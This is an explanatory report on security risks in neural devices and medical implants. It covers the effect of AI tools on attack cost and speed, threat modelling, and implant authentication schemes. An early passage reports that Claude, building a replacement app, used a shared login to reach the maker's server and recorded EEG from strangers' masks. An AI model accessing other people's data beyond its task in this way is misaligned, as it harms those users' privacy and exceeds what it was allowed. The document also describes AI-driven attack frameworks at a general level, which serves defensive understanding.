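In early 2026 the owner of a smart sleep mask discovered that he could read strangers' brain signals over the internet. In *My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker*, the owner, aimilios, writes that he got the mask on Kickstarter from a small Chinese company. The mask records EEG and can electrically stimulate the muscles around the eyes. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other people's brainwaves* identifies the owner as Aimilios Hatzistamou, an AI engineer.

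The mask kept disconnecting, so Hatzistamou asked Anthropic's model Claude to build a replacement for the maker's app. While working on this, Claude came across a login shared by every copy of the app. The login also gave access to the server that passes messages to and from the company's devices, and data from other customers began to arrive. Claude recorded a couple of minutes of EEG from two masks. One wearer seemed to be in REM sleep, the stage when most dreaming happens, and the other in deep sleep. By Hatzistamou's account, Claude did almost all the technical work in one 30-minute session.

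About 25 of the company's devices were active at the time. Tom's Hardware describes all of them as masks, but aimilios also lists air quality monitors and room occupancy sensors. Even data from these could be sensitive, since an occupancy sensor can reveal when somebody is at home.

Hatzistamou concluded that the same login would let somebody send electrical pulses to a stranger's mask during sleep. He had controlled the stimulation on his own mask, but he does not report trying it on anyone else's. He therefore demonstrated the exposure of brain data but inferred the remote stimulation from how the server worked. The pulses would reach the muscles around the eyes, not the brain, but a sleeping person would have trouble noticing them and taking the mask off.

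He informed the company but, like the Leuven team with its neurostimulator, withheld the name from the public. The case has no public CVE or severity score, and no public record shows that the company has fixed the server.

A similar mistake at a larger company could expose far more people. Scientific American reported that Entertech, a Chinese maker of brain-sensing wearables, had collected millions of raw EEG recordings from people around the world, along with personal information and records of how they used its devices and apps. The magazine did not allege a breach.

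### Causes and reach

| Product | Cause | Where the attacker must be | What it allowed | CVSS v3 score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow FL-100 | Credential shared by all units | Bluetooth range | Changing stimulation, overriding safety limits | 8.1 | Firmware update |
| Pulsetto stimulator | Hidden commands without authentication | Bluetooth range | Disabling electrical safety mechanisms, changing output | 8.1 | None; maker has not responded |
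| Mendi headset | No encryption | Bluetooth range | Reading blood-flow data from the brain | 3.1 | None public; maker did not respond |
| Unnamed sleep mask | Login shared by all copies of the app | Anywhere with internet access | Reading EEG, probably also stimulating | None public | None public |

These mistakes also occur outside brain technology. Shared credentials, hidden functions and unencrypted transmission each have an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of the types of error that lead to security flaws. The remedies are also well known. A maker can give each unit its own key, remove test commands before sale, and require the encryption that Bluetooth Low Energy already includes.

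Some hospital equipment also has hidden functions. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a patient monitor whose firmware contained commands to connect to an internet address registered to a university, not the manufacturer. CISA saw the monitor attempt the connection but did not see it succeed. The weakness is the same type as Pulsetto's, but the monitor tries to connect over a network by itself, whereas the stimulator only accepts commands from somebody nearby.

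The makers of the FL-100 and the sleep mask each relied on one secret for all their customers. An attacker who knew the FL-100's credential still had to get within Bluetooth range of each victim, but the mask's login gave access to a server that was already connected to every active device.

CVSS captures little of this difference. If a scorer rated the damage to confidentiality and integrity as high, the mask's flaw would get 9.1 under version 3.1, one point more than the FL-100's. The extra point reflects only how easily an attacker can reach the vulnerable system. The base score has no term for the number of people one attack could affect.

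A central server can also make repairs faster. The mask's maker could protect every customer at once by limiting what the shared login can read and control. Flow's update protects only the headsets whose users install it, and someone who puts the FL-100 away after a course of treatment may not open the app again until their depression returns.

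## How AI tools change the cost and speed of attacks

The sleep mask's owner only wanted a better app, but the AI model he was using came across the exposed server during a 30-minute session. This case doesn't show how much time AI saves, because nobody knows how long he would have needed without it. The best measurement so far comes from networking software used in many kinds of devices.

### Finding flaws in embedded software

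In November 2026, the security company Forescout published a test of whether generally available AI models could, on a limited budget, find flaws in embedded software, the software built into devices. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team confirmed 99 flaws in 10 TCP/IP stacks, the components that let a device communicate over a network. Sixty-six were previously unknown, and about half of those were high or critical severity.

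The affected stacks run in industrial, networking and medical equipment. Siemens has identified affected building controllers, and other manufacturers are still investigating. An implant that communicates only by Bluetooth may not contain a TCP/IP stack, but a clinician's tablet, a home monitor or a manufacturer's server does. The flaws, such as copying more data into a block of memory than it can hold or mishandling network data, also resemble those in Bluetooth software.

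Forescout built its system from Claude models and existing security tools. Scanners first searched the code for suspicious patterns, using 32 rules from the team's earlier investigations. AI agents, language models that use tools and carry out many steps on their own, then checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code and exploit it. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw. It worked on compiled software as well as open-source code, so keeping source code secret protects a maker less than it used to.

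People still did much of the work. They reviewed and refined the scanning rules and could step in during the final stage. The automated process produced 312 candidate flaws, not counting duplicates, and testing and review confirmed only about a third of them. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80.

Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports Forescout's estimate that the same work would have taken nine months without AI. For one person working 40 hours a week, nine months (39 weeks) is about 1,560 hours, roughly 17 times the 90 hours the work took with AI.

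That ratio is probably too high for somebody starting from nothing. The nine months come from Project Memoria, a Forescout investigation of 2020 and 2021 that covered a different set of stacks. Project Memoria had already examined seven of the 10 stacks in the new test. The 90 hours also exclude the time spent building the system. If that had taken three months, or 520 hours, the ratio for the first project would fall to 1,560 / 610, or about 2.6 to 1. Over ten projects of the same size, it would rise to about 11 to 1, because the team has to build the system only once.

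Using the models cost $1,200 to $2,300 in total, or about $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw, excluding salaries. An attacker could spend less time on validation than Forescout did, since one usable flaw may be enough.

Forescout sells security products for connected devices, so it benefits when customers worry about such flaws. It also chose the comparison behind the nine-month figure. The flaws are better evidence than the ratio because the makers of the affected products can check them.

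### A missing skill in the Elecbrakes case

A smaller case shows that an AI model can analyze app code for people who cannot read it themselves. Elecbrakes makes trailer brake controllers that take commands over Bluetooth Low Energy. Patrick Forck, who owned one, noticed while driving that his remote control had connected to a stranger's trailer. Element Digital's *Brake Check* (2026) recounts how he and his colleague Jeremy McCarthy investigated. Both work in infrastructure, cloud and security, but neither could read the internal code of an Android app, so they had Claude analyze it. They found that the controller accepted commands without authentication.

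Anyone within Bluetooth range could apply or release a trailer's brakes or change their force. Reyes (2026), in *Elecbrakes Bluetooth Flaws Let Nearby Attackers Brake Trailers*, puts that range at up to about 100 meters. gHale (2026), in *Elecbrakes Updates EB2, VM1, ELBC2000*, reports the three CVEs in CISA's advisory. The missing authentication and the lack of protection against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again, each scored 9.6 under CVSS version 3. An unprotected route for firmware updates scored 6.1. Forck and McCarthy tested only their own equipment and did not try to install altered firmware. Elecbrakes knows of no damage or injury from the flaws.

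The two men reported the problem on May 18, 2026, and Elecbrakes released a fix for its two current models on July 6. A phone or remote must now pair with the controller before it can send commands, and pairing requires physical access to the controller. An older model, the ELBC 2000, has the same vulnerability but no fix yet. Elecbrakes has advised ELBC 2000 owners to keep their own phone or remote connected whenever the controller is in use.

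As with the Flow headset, users have to install the update themselves. Elecbrakes alerted nearly 40,000 app users, and Reyes reports that 60 to 70% of the controllers that connect daily now have the fix. The share among all controllers is probably lower, because people who rarely tow a trailer rarely open the app.

Like Elecbrakes, the Pulsetto nerve stimulator obeys commands without checking who sent them. A Bluetooth specialist could have found the Elecbrakes flaw without AI, and Forck already had a strong hint from his remote. He and McCarthy knew from long experience what bad security looks like. The one skill they lacked was Bluetooth expertise, and without Claude they would have had to learn it or hire someone who had it.

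### From a flaw to an attack

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to build a working attack and carry it out against a particular target. The evidence that AI helps is strongest for finding flaws, but it is growing for the other two steps.

*Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) describes a test of how quickly and cheaply an AI agent with limited resources could reproduce flaws that the security company Claroty had already found in Danfoss refrigeration controllers. Reaching full control took 30 minutes. Claroty knew the flaws existed, so the task was easier than examining an unfamiliar product. The company also sells protection for such equipment. It ran the test after attackers disrupted Danfoss systems in French supermarkets, though nobody has confirmed how those attackers got in.

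*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how Forescout researchers used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of WAGO industrial controller to another. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and left the controller unusable.

An unreliable attack can do more harm to an implant user than to a factory. An attacker who tried to take over a factory machine but only made it stop working would consider the attack a failure. If an implant stopped working in the same way, its user would lose their treatment or their speech, and might need surgery to replace the implant.

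Martin (2026) reported on September 22 in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

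Two months later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through a break-in. Developers built them so organizations could test their own defenses, but attackers now run them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

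A framework called Artex was reportedly used to break into the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC also named five other frameworks and noted that individual tools come and go.

The newest official evaluation suggests that AI models can now carry out much of a network attack on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well a model can break in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, even though it contained no planted flaw for them to find. One model broke into the hardened network on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

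On December 1, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* described the result as a significant step up. The NCSC now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. That warning would apply to a neural device maker that last assessed its product in 2024.

For the woman in the example, these results are most relevant to the cloud server and the clinic's network, which resemble the tested systems. They are much less relevant to the radio link to her implant. The frameworks used in the recent attacks target organizations over the internet, and none of these official warnings concerns an attack on a neural device.

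### What AI does not remove

An attacker who wants to send commands to the example implant still needs a transmitter close to the patient, because AI cannot extend the range of a radio. This protects her well against attackers in other countries, unless one of them takes control of a device already near her, such as her phone.

Access to hardware also remains an obstacle, though a smaller one than before. The Leuven researchers had a programmer to study, the Norwegian students had a pacemaker that surgeons had removed, and Forck owned his brake controller. AI lets people learn more from software alone, such as a phone app or a copy of the firmware. A reliable attack still needs testing on real equipment, which can be lost in the process, as a controller was in the WAGO experiment. Headsets are easier to replace than experimental implants, which are not sold to the public.

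Attackers may also lack knowledge of the individual brain. The effect of a given current depends on where the electrodes sit and on the patient's condition, so a setting that helps one person may cause side effects in another. To produce a particular effect, an attacker would need the patient's settings and medical history, or would have to experiment and watch the results. This does little to prevent what Pugh and colleagues call blind attacks, such as switching off a stimulator, which require no knowledge of the patient. It is also less of an obstacle to attacks on decoders. Madhavapeddy reports that language models can supply the neuroscience needed to forge a brain signal that a headset's decoder accepts, without any data from the headset's user.

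Finally, an attacker needs a motive. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Most criminals want money, and they can get it more easily than by tampering with a stimulator. That may be the main reason no attack on a patient's neural implant has been confirmed.

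Lower costs, however, make attacks worthwhile for people with weaker motives. At an assumed $100 an hour, 1,560 hours of expert work costs $156,000, while 90 hours plus $2,300 for the models costs $11,300. An attacker willing to spend $50,000 could afford only the cheaper search. For a stalker or an angry relative, who has a motive but neither the money nor the training, no longer needing expertise probably matters more than the lower price. Such a person may also live with the patient, so the device's limited radio range would offer no protection.

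### Whether familiar attacks matter

The NCSC largely accepts the objection that AI tools make attacks faster and cheaper but not novel. Martin reports that the agency has seen attackers exploit no new weaknesses and believes that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The remedies need not be new either. For example, a stimulator that authenticated every command would stop the simplest attacks on its radio link, whether a person or an AI agent sent the commands.

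The published flaws in neural devices are old mistakes, such as missing authentication, shared passwords and unencrypted data, and many products still contain them. The time and expertise needed to exploit these flaws gave users some protection. Medtronic relied on this when it argued that harming a patient through the Conexus flaws would take detailed knowledge of several fields. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says attackers can now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organizations used to tolerate.

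The speed of attacks matters because repairs take time. After the December evaluation, the NCSC urged IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies. Patching that fast may be possible for a web server, but Medtronic released the last Conexus patches about 27 months after the public notice.

AI-driven attacks on implants may be hard to detect, even though the NCSC reassures organizations that such attacks are currently "noisy" and easy to spot. Detection requires somebody to watch the traffic. A hospital can monitor its network and a manufacturer can monitor its server, but few people could notice unusual Bluetooth messages in a patient's bedroom. Future tools may also be stealthier.

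The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years. The attacks would exploit longstanding weaknesses that organizations left unfixed to save money. Neural devices are not critical infrastructure in this sense, but people also depend on them physically, and they too have old software and slow repairs.

### Sorting safeguards by what they rest on

Whether a safeguard will last depends on what would have to change for it to fail. The table sorts examples from neural and heart devices on that basis.

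| What the safeguard rests on | Examples | Effect of better AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's effort or ignorance | Unpublished protocols, hidden commands, credentials shared by all units, the need for specialist knowledge | Weakens it directly |
| The defender's speed | Patches, monitoring, warnings to users | Weakens it unless defenders speed up as much as attackers |
| Mathematics | Encryption, digital signatures, a separate secret key for each device | Little, if the maker implements it correctly |
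| Physical limits | Very short radio range, no network connection, a circuit that cannot deliver more than a set current | Little, though attackers may find a way around it |

AI most directly weakens safeguards that assume an attacker lacks labor or knowledge, because it supplies both. An undocumented protocol protects a device only until someone works it out, and the Elecbrakes case shows how easily two people can now get past a gap in their skills. A shared credential fails more completely, because a single discovery exposes every unit. These safeguards can still slow an attacker, but a maker cannot predict for how long.

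Defenses that rely on the defender's speed weaken as attacks get faster, because they work only if users install a fix before the attack is ready. Users are exposed for the time the maker takes to prepare a fix, plus the time they take to install it, minus the time the attacker takes to build an attack. Suppose that a maker and an attacker learn of a flaw on the same day. The maker releases a fix after seven weeks, as Elecbrakes did, and a patient installs it four weeks later. An attacker who needed nine months, or 39 weeks, would be 28 weeks too late. At Forescout's ratio, the attacker would need a little over two weeks, which would leave the patient exposed for almost nine weeks.

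The ratio applies to finding flaws, so the gain for a complete attack may be smaller. The attacker may also find the flaw before anyone else does.

Implant makers can use the same AI tools to find and fix flaws, but AI shortens only part of their work. They must still test each fix, meet regulatory requirements and get it to every patient. Fixes can be slow to arrive outside medicine too. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, that the company found with an internal research model. Anthropic helped patch the flaw but expects that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Many implants stay in the body for years, so someone may find flaws in their software long after its developers have moved on.

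Mathematical safeguards resist attack better because extra effort barely affects them. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Working 17 times faster is equivalent to shortening the key by about four bits, and working a million times faster is equivalent to shortening it by about 20, which still leaves 108. AI is more likely to help an attacker find a mistake in how the encryption is used, such as a phone app storing the key in readable form. A mathematical discovery could also break a particular encryption method, so a device implanted for a decade needs a secure way to switch to another.

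Physical limits hold no matter what the attacker knows. If a circuit cannot deliver a dangerous current, no command can make it do so. But such a limit often reduces the harm from an attack without preventing it. An attacker who could not raise the example implant's current above a safe level might still switch the stimulation off.

Some safeguards belong in a different row from the one their name suggests. The FL-100's authentication depended on nobody discovering the shared credential, although it looked mathematical. A stimulation limit in the example implant's firmware would look physical, but anyone who could install new firmware could remove it, so its strength would depend on how the implant checks updates. If the implant required a valid digital signature from the maker, the limit would depend on mathematics and on how well the maker guarded its signing key. If the implant accepted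 updates from anyone who knew an unpublished procedure, the limit would depend on attackers' ignorance of that procedure.

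## Deciding which attacks to design against

No maker can guard a neural device equally well against every attack. An implant has a small battery and little computing power, and most safeguards use some of both or make the device harder to operate. Designers therefore write a threat model, which describes what they are protecting, from whom, and how an attack could reach it. Two competent teams can write different threat models for the same implant, mostly because they imagine different attackers.

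### Building a threat model

The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) is the standard introduction for device makers. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and MDIC, a medical device consortium, wrote it with FDA funding, but FDA did not adopt it as official guidance. Designers who follow it ask what they are building, what could go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did the job well. Its main example is an invented ankle monitor with a phone app and a cloud service, a setup much like the example implant's.

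Answering the first question requires a diagram of every component and data flow, marked wherever data leave the maker's control. For the woman with the example device, the diagram has to include her phone and home network, although the maker sells neither.

Designers then go through the drawing connection by connection. A common checklist, STRIDE, covers six kinds of threat: posing as somebody else, tampering with data, denying an action afterwards, leaking information, blocking a service, and gaining powers one shouldn't have. For example, a stranger's phone could pose as the user's when connecting to the implant. Denying an action afterwards is easy to skip, but it is why an implant needs to record who connected.

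For each threat, the maker can remove the feature that creates it, reduce the risk, accept it, or pass it on to someone else. Dropping remote programming would close one route from the server to the implant's settings, but patients would lose the faster improvement seen in the remote programming trial. Passing a risk on is legitimate if the recipient knows about it and can act on it. MITRE and MDIC warn against doing so without telling the recipient, or with only broad advice, such as telling a hospital to install a device on a secure network.

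FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that makers treat hospital networks as hostile, with an attacker who can alter, drop and replay traffic. It also recommends a threat model that covers everything from the supply chain through maintenance to disposal.

### The average patient or every route

Schroder and colleagues model a typical patient with a modern wireless implant. They sort threats by the four kinds of access in CVSS and give physical attacks the least attention because an implant is hard to reach. If a BCI can connect to a network, they would address network and adjacent threats first, since a remote attacker could be anywhere in the world. They expect most attackers to be opportunists with little skill, but acknowledge that prominent people face more targeted attacks and that state-backed teams may find methods their model misses.

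Based on these assumptions, Schroder and colleagues would require encryption for data leaving the implant. To save power, they would leave it optional for data stored inside, provided that the implant has no physical ports.

Bagley and colleagues aim to list every attack route, including several that an average-case model leaves out. They start with the supply chain because a change made in a factory or in transit can stay hidden for years. As a precedent, they cite a widely used contactless access card whose hardware contained a backdoor.

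The attacks to design against include reading the signals that leak from hardware, since every chip gives off faint traces of what it is computing. Researchers have used such signals to recover secret keys from other electronics at distances of several meters. Equipment that can disturb a nearby chip so that it skips a security check now costs less than a few hundred dollars.

The threat model includes the brain because it is a source of private information and an attacker can injure it. Brain signals can also be faked before they reach any software. In one experiment, a radio transmitter about three meters away made EEG equipment record false brain activity, and the attack worked through walls.

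Some of the disagreement is only about scope. Schroder and colleagues consider implants, while Bagley and colleagues also cover headsets, which they expect to be the most common targets because more people will own them. Their substantive disagreement is about how much the body protects an implant. Touching an implant requires surgery, but some of the attacks that Bagley and colleagues list only require the attacker to be nearby. But most of their hardware examples come from ordinary electronics, and they concede that the skull weakens some of these signals.

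For a maker deciding what to fix first, Schroder and colleagues have the better order, because network attacks require the least from the attacker. Their description of the attacker is more dated. They still plan for an opportunist with little skill, even though they mark all seven of the consequences they list, from data theft to incorrect speech, as amplified by AI. An AI model can now supply much of the skill that such an attacker lacks.

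Supply-chain attacks are an exception to the order. They may be unlikely, but the maker has to address them before the first implant surgery, because replacing a bad chip afterwards requires another surgery.

### What an attacker could do to a patient

*Brainjacking* (Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, 2016) introduced the distinction between blind and targeted attacks, which sorts attacks on deep brain stimulators by what the attacker has to know. Pugh and colleagues later applied the distinction to patients' autonomy.

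A blind attacker, who knows nothing about the patient, might switch off the stimulator, drain its battery, steal its data or try to injure tissue. A brief loss of stimulation is often only a nuisance, because the patient can turn the stimulator back on, but in several disorders a sudden stop can cause serious rebound symptoms. If an attack permanently disabled the implant, the patient would need surgery to replace it.

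A targeted attack uses knowledge of the patient's condition and electrodes to produce a chosen effect, such as worse symptoms, pain or a change in mood. Pycroft and colleagues call several of these attacks highly speculative. In *The latest cyber security threat?*, an article for a general audience, Pycroft adds that they would take great technical skill and a way to monitor the victim. Stolen medical records could supply some of this knowledge, so a data breach might enable a targeted attack by someone who could previously mount only an untargeted one.

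The distinction between blind and targeted attacks matters for design because some safeguards work against only one kind. A limit on current can stop a blind attempt to injure tissue, but it can't stop a targeted attacker from choosing a harmful setting below the limit.

Researchers disagree about how bad the worst case would be. Pycroft and colleagues think these attacks are unlikely to kill directly, though they could cause serious harm. Bagley and colleagues think they could kill, because the wrong kind of stimulation could set off a seizure, and a prolonged seizure can damage the brain or be fatal. Both groups base their views on medical knowledge, not on real attacks.

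Public fears extend to outside control of a person's thoughts. *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (Kozai, 2026) explains why the technology can't do this. Kozai, a neural engineer, compares the brain to an office building. A normal signal is a request from one office to another that can handle it. Stimulation puts a charge on the wires in the walls, so everyone connected gets a garbled message with no sender or address.

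The results in volunteers are correspondingly crude. In the brain's hand area, one electrode produces buzzing, the next produces tapping, and one farther away produces a feeling of cooling. Stimulating the visual area makes people see separate spots that don't form a picture. Producing even one such sensation takes months of work with somebody who reports what they feel, and an attacker wouldn't have those reports. Kozai estimates that a seamless artificial world would take millions of electrodes, more than would fit in the skull.

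This is a good argument against implanted thoughts or scenes, which would need a precise message. Much of the harm in a threat model needs no message at all:

- Switching off a stimulator takes no precision, and neither does injury. *Direct Electrical Stimulation in Electrocorticographic Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2019) lists seizures and tissue damage among the risks of stimulating through electrodes on the brain's surface, where the example implant's electrodes sit.
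- Deep brain stimulation is itself crude, yet it relieves tremor, and its known side effects include changes in mood and impulse control. An attacker might be able to provoke such a change in some patients without being able to choose what they think or do.
- A corrupted decoder could make the woman's phone speak false words without any stimulation reaching her brain.

### A ranking for the example device

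Suppose that 2,000 people have the example device and that each clinic tablet serves 40 of them. The table lists five threats in the order the maker might deal with them.

| Threat | Worst harm | Access needed | People reachable at once | Effect of cheaper attack labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bad decoder update from a hijacked server | Loss of speech, false words | Internet | All 2,000 | Large |
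| 2. Takeover of the patient's phone | Loss of speech, false words, a switch to another prepared program | Internet, through the phone | One per phone, more if the app has a flaw | Large |
| 3. False commands sent to the implant by radio | Injury, unwanted stimulation, loss of therapy | Bluetooth range | One, or a few in a waiting room | Medium: the flaw is easier to find, but the attacker must still be nearby |
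| 4. Tampering with a clinic tablet | Injury, unwanted stimulation, loss of therapy | Touch | One at a time, up to 40 as they visit | Small to medium |
| 5. Implant altered before delivery | Any of the above, plus surgery to remove it | Factory or shipment | One batch | Small |

For any one patient, the tablet flaw is worse than the server flaw, because it could injure her, while the server flaw would take away her speech. But the server attack could reach 2,000 people, 50 times as many as the 40 the tablet attack could reach. If both attacks succeeded completely, the server attack would do more total harm unless an injury were more than 50 times as bad as the loss of speech. An injury might be that much worse if the maker could reverse the update within an hour, but probably not if people went without speech for weeks.

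Attacks on the server take priority over tampering with the tablet because the server is easier to reach. Anyone with an internet connection can try to attack it, as often as they like, with an AI agent doing much of the work, whereas an attacker has to get into a clinic to alter the tablet.

The first row also depends on how the implant is designed to treat settings sent through the server, which relays remote programming sessions. If the implant trusted any such setting, the server flaw could injure all 2,000 people and the comparison would no longer be close.

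CVSS version 3.1 ranks the two attacks in the same order, at 9.1 and 6.1, but only because they need different kinds of access. It ignores the number of people affected. Version 4.0 has optional labels for whether an attacker could automate the whole attack and how much one success would yield, but neither changes the score, according to *CVSS V4.0* by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A maker has to count the people separately, and the FDA recommends a dedicated analysis of attacks that could harm several patients at once.

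The table omits probability because FDA holds that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents. FDA says makers should instead ask how easily somebody could exploit a flaw, and expect that to get easier over the device's life. The last column matters most because an implant designed today may still be in use in ten years, and the threats marked "large" will probably grow fastest.

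The order of the last three rows is debatable and would change for some patients. Dick Cheney reportedly had the wireless function of his heart defibrillator disabled while he was US vice president, for fear of assassination. For someone in his position, or someone with a violent partner, the radio link should rank first. Even if the average patient has no one trying to harm them, a product with thousands of users will probably have a few who do.

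### Common mistakes

Designers often leave the phone out of the threat model because another company made it. Bagley and colleagues point out that some phone makers provide security updates for only a couple of years and that none is likely to accept liability for an attack on an implant. The implant's maker is therefore left responsible for such attacks, and the implant may outlast several of its user's phones.

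MITRE and MDIC warn that a team can adjust the inputs to a threat's score until it falls below the level that requires action, so they advise against letting a score alone decide whether a risk is acceptable. They also caution against treating a lack of past break-ins as proof of security.

Assuming that nobody would bother to attack is a poor basis for a design, because attackers' motives vary so much. Pycroft and colleagues recall that in 2008 attackers filled a website for people with epilepsy with flashing images meant to trigger seizures, apparently for amusement.

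An attacker may mean well. Pugh and colleagues imagine a woman with severe anorexia who no longer wants the brain stimulation that has been helping her eat, and whose parents consider taking control of the device. A threat model that listed only criminals would leave out the parents, who may live in the same house and know the code to her phone.

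## Controlling who can send commands to an implant

An implant has to reject commands from strangers but accept them from a doctor who has never connected to it before, because its user may be unconscious in an emergency room far from home. It has to do this for years on a small battery. Schroder and colleagues put the working life of BCIs at 12 to 15 years, with no physical access after surgery. An implant also has no screen or keyboard for entering a password. Many older medical devices avoid the conflict by treating every connection as authorized.

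*Heart-to-Heart (H2H)* (Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar, 2013) assumes that an ambulance crew has no time to ask anyone for an implant's key, and that no worldwide system will certify every programming device. *IMDfence* (Siddiqi, Doerr and Strydis, 2020) adds that emergency access can't depend on the patient's help, and that an attacker must not be able to falsely trigger the implant's emergency mode.

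Siddiqi and colleagues also point out that commercial implants have no true emergency access. An ambulance crew is unlikely to know an implant's make and model, and can't carry every manufacturer's programming device. Leaving an implant open for emergencies therefore helps rescuers less than it seems to, and an attacker who knows the model can prepare the right equipment.

### How two devices prove identity and agree on a key

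Suppose that the example implant and the clinician's tablet already hold the same secret key. A typical session starts like this:

1. The tablet sends its name and a nonce, a random number that it will never use again.
2. The implant replies with its own nonce and a short code computed from both nonces and the secret key. Only a device that holds the key can compute this code.
3. The tablet checks the code and returns a different one, computed from the same ingredients. Each device has now shown that it holds the key, and the key itself has never crossed the radio link.
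4. Both devices compute a session key from the secret key and the two nonces. They use it only until the session ends.
5. The tablet encrypts each command with the session key and adds a serial number and another code. The implant rejects any command whose code is wrong or whose number it has already seen.

The nonces protect against an attacker who records a genuine session and plays it back. The recording contains answers to old nonces, so the implant rejects it.

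Two devices that share no secret can set up an encrypted connection. In a public-key exchange, each device keeps a private number and sends a public value computed from it. Both can then compute the same key, but an eavesdropper who has only the public values can't. Neither device can verify from this exchange who is at the other end.

Rostami and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker sets up one encrypted connection with the implant and another with the real programmer, then passes messages between them. The attacker reads everything, even though both connections are properly encrypted. If the programmer sends a password, the attacker forwards that too. To prevent this, the devices have to tie the proof of identity to one particular connection, so that it does not work on any other.

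Encryption alone doesn't prove that a message is new or unaltered, or that the person holding the tablet is allowed to use it. A product description that mentions only "encryption" therefore doesn't establish who can send commands to the implant. Siddiqi and colleagues found the same gap in several commercial implants that pair with patients' phones over Bluetooth Low Energy, whose makers don't disclose the pairing method. One common protection, comparing a number on two screens, can't work because an implant has no screen.

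### A separate key for every implant

Siddiqi and colleagues would give each implant its own secret key at the factory and store a copy on the server of the hospital that implants it. For the woman with the example device, a session would begin when her doctor put a personal smart card into the tablet and entered a PIN. The tablet and the implant would exchange nonces, and the tablet would pass them to the server. The server would check the card, create a session key, and return one encrypted copy for the tablet and another that only her implant could open. The implant would check for its own nonce in its copy, which would show that the server approved this session and not an earlier one.

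The tablet and the implant don't need to share a secret in advance, so the hospital can replace a tablet without changing anything in the implant. The server's message also includes the user's role. A nurse might only be allowed to read data, while a doctor could change the therapy and a technician could install firmware. Schroder and colleagues similarly recommend separate logins for viewing and for making changes, and want the patient to be able to reset or block either one.

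The doctor's card also signs each command that changes the therapy, and the implant stores the signature. An investigator could then find out whose card signed the command for a harmful setting, which is often impossible with current implants. The server can refuse changes requested from outside the hospital or outside the doctor's working hours, to make a stolen card less useful.

The team measured the design's energy use on commercial chips and checked its security with AVISPA, a program that searches for ways to intercept or replay messages. This kind of check can find errors in the design, but not mistakes that engineers might make when they turn it into code.

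The scheme's main weakness is the hospital's server. A thief who copied its keys could access every implant registered there, so Siddiqi and colleagues assume that special hardware prevents even the staff from reading the keys. The server also has to be reachable. When a patient travels abroad, the foreign hospital can contact the home hospital through the manufacturer's server, but without an internet connection the implant needs another way to authenticate a doctor.

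Bagley and colleagues prefer keys derived from tiny manufacturing differences in each chip, because the factory then never has to record them. This removes one place where an attacker could steal keys. A hospital server that shares a key with the implant would still need a copy.

### Access by touch

Marin and colleagues, who showed that they could control a neurostimulator by radio, proposed a remedy in which the implant makes a new key for each session and gives it to any device programmer that touches the patient's skin for a few seconds. This method needs no server or previously shared secret.

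Implants often lack a hardware source of random numbers, so the Leuven scheme takes its randomness from the brain. The implant's electrodes measure the combined electrical activity of nearby neurons. Marin and colleagues keep only the finest detail of each measurement and filter it to make it less predictable. This produces a 128-bit key, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers propose scheme to secure brain implants*. The implant then takes about 1.5 seconds to send the key through its metal case and the patient's skin as an electrical signal of under a thousandth of a volt. A receiver a few centimeters away can't pick up the signal.

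The team estimated that each bit of the output carried about 0.91 bits of real randomness, so a 128-bit key would contain about 116 bits of randomness, which is ample. However, their example brain signal came from a mouse. Parkinson's disease can make brain activity unusually rhythmic, so a maker would have to repeat the measurement in patients. The team built a proof of concept but excluded the threat of a hacked smartwatch, which already touches the patient's skin.

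Rostami and colleagues' scheme also requires touch but sends no key through the skin. The programmer and the implant both time the patient's heartbeats, and the implant grants access if the two sets of readings nearly match. The interval between beats varies slightly and unpredictably, so each interval yields about four random bits. The implant compares 15 intervals, which takes 11 to 15 seconds.

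The readings never match perfectly, so the implant gives less weight to the bits that most often differ between legitimate devices. The team calculated from public heart recordings that a legitimate programmer would fail once in 10,000 attempts and a random guess would succeed 2.7 times in a billion.

A chance of 2.7 in a billion corresponds to a secret of only about 28 bits. A computer could try every possibility quickly if it could test them by itself, but here each guess requires new heartbeats and the implant makes the attacker wait after a failure, so faster software doesn't improve the odds. At 30 seconds per guess, an attacker who stayed within radio range for a year would make about a million guesses and have a 0.3% chance of success.

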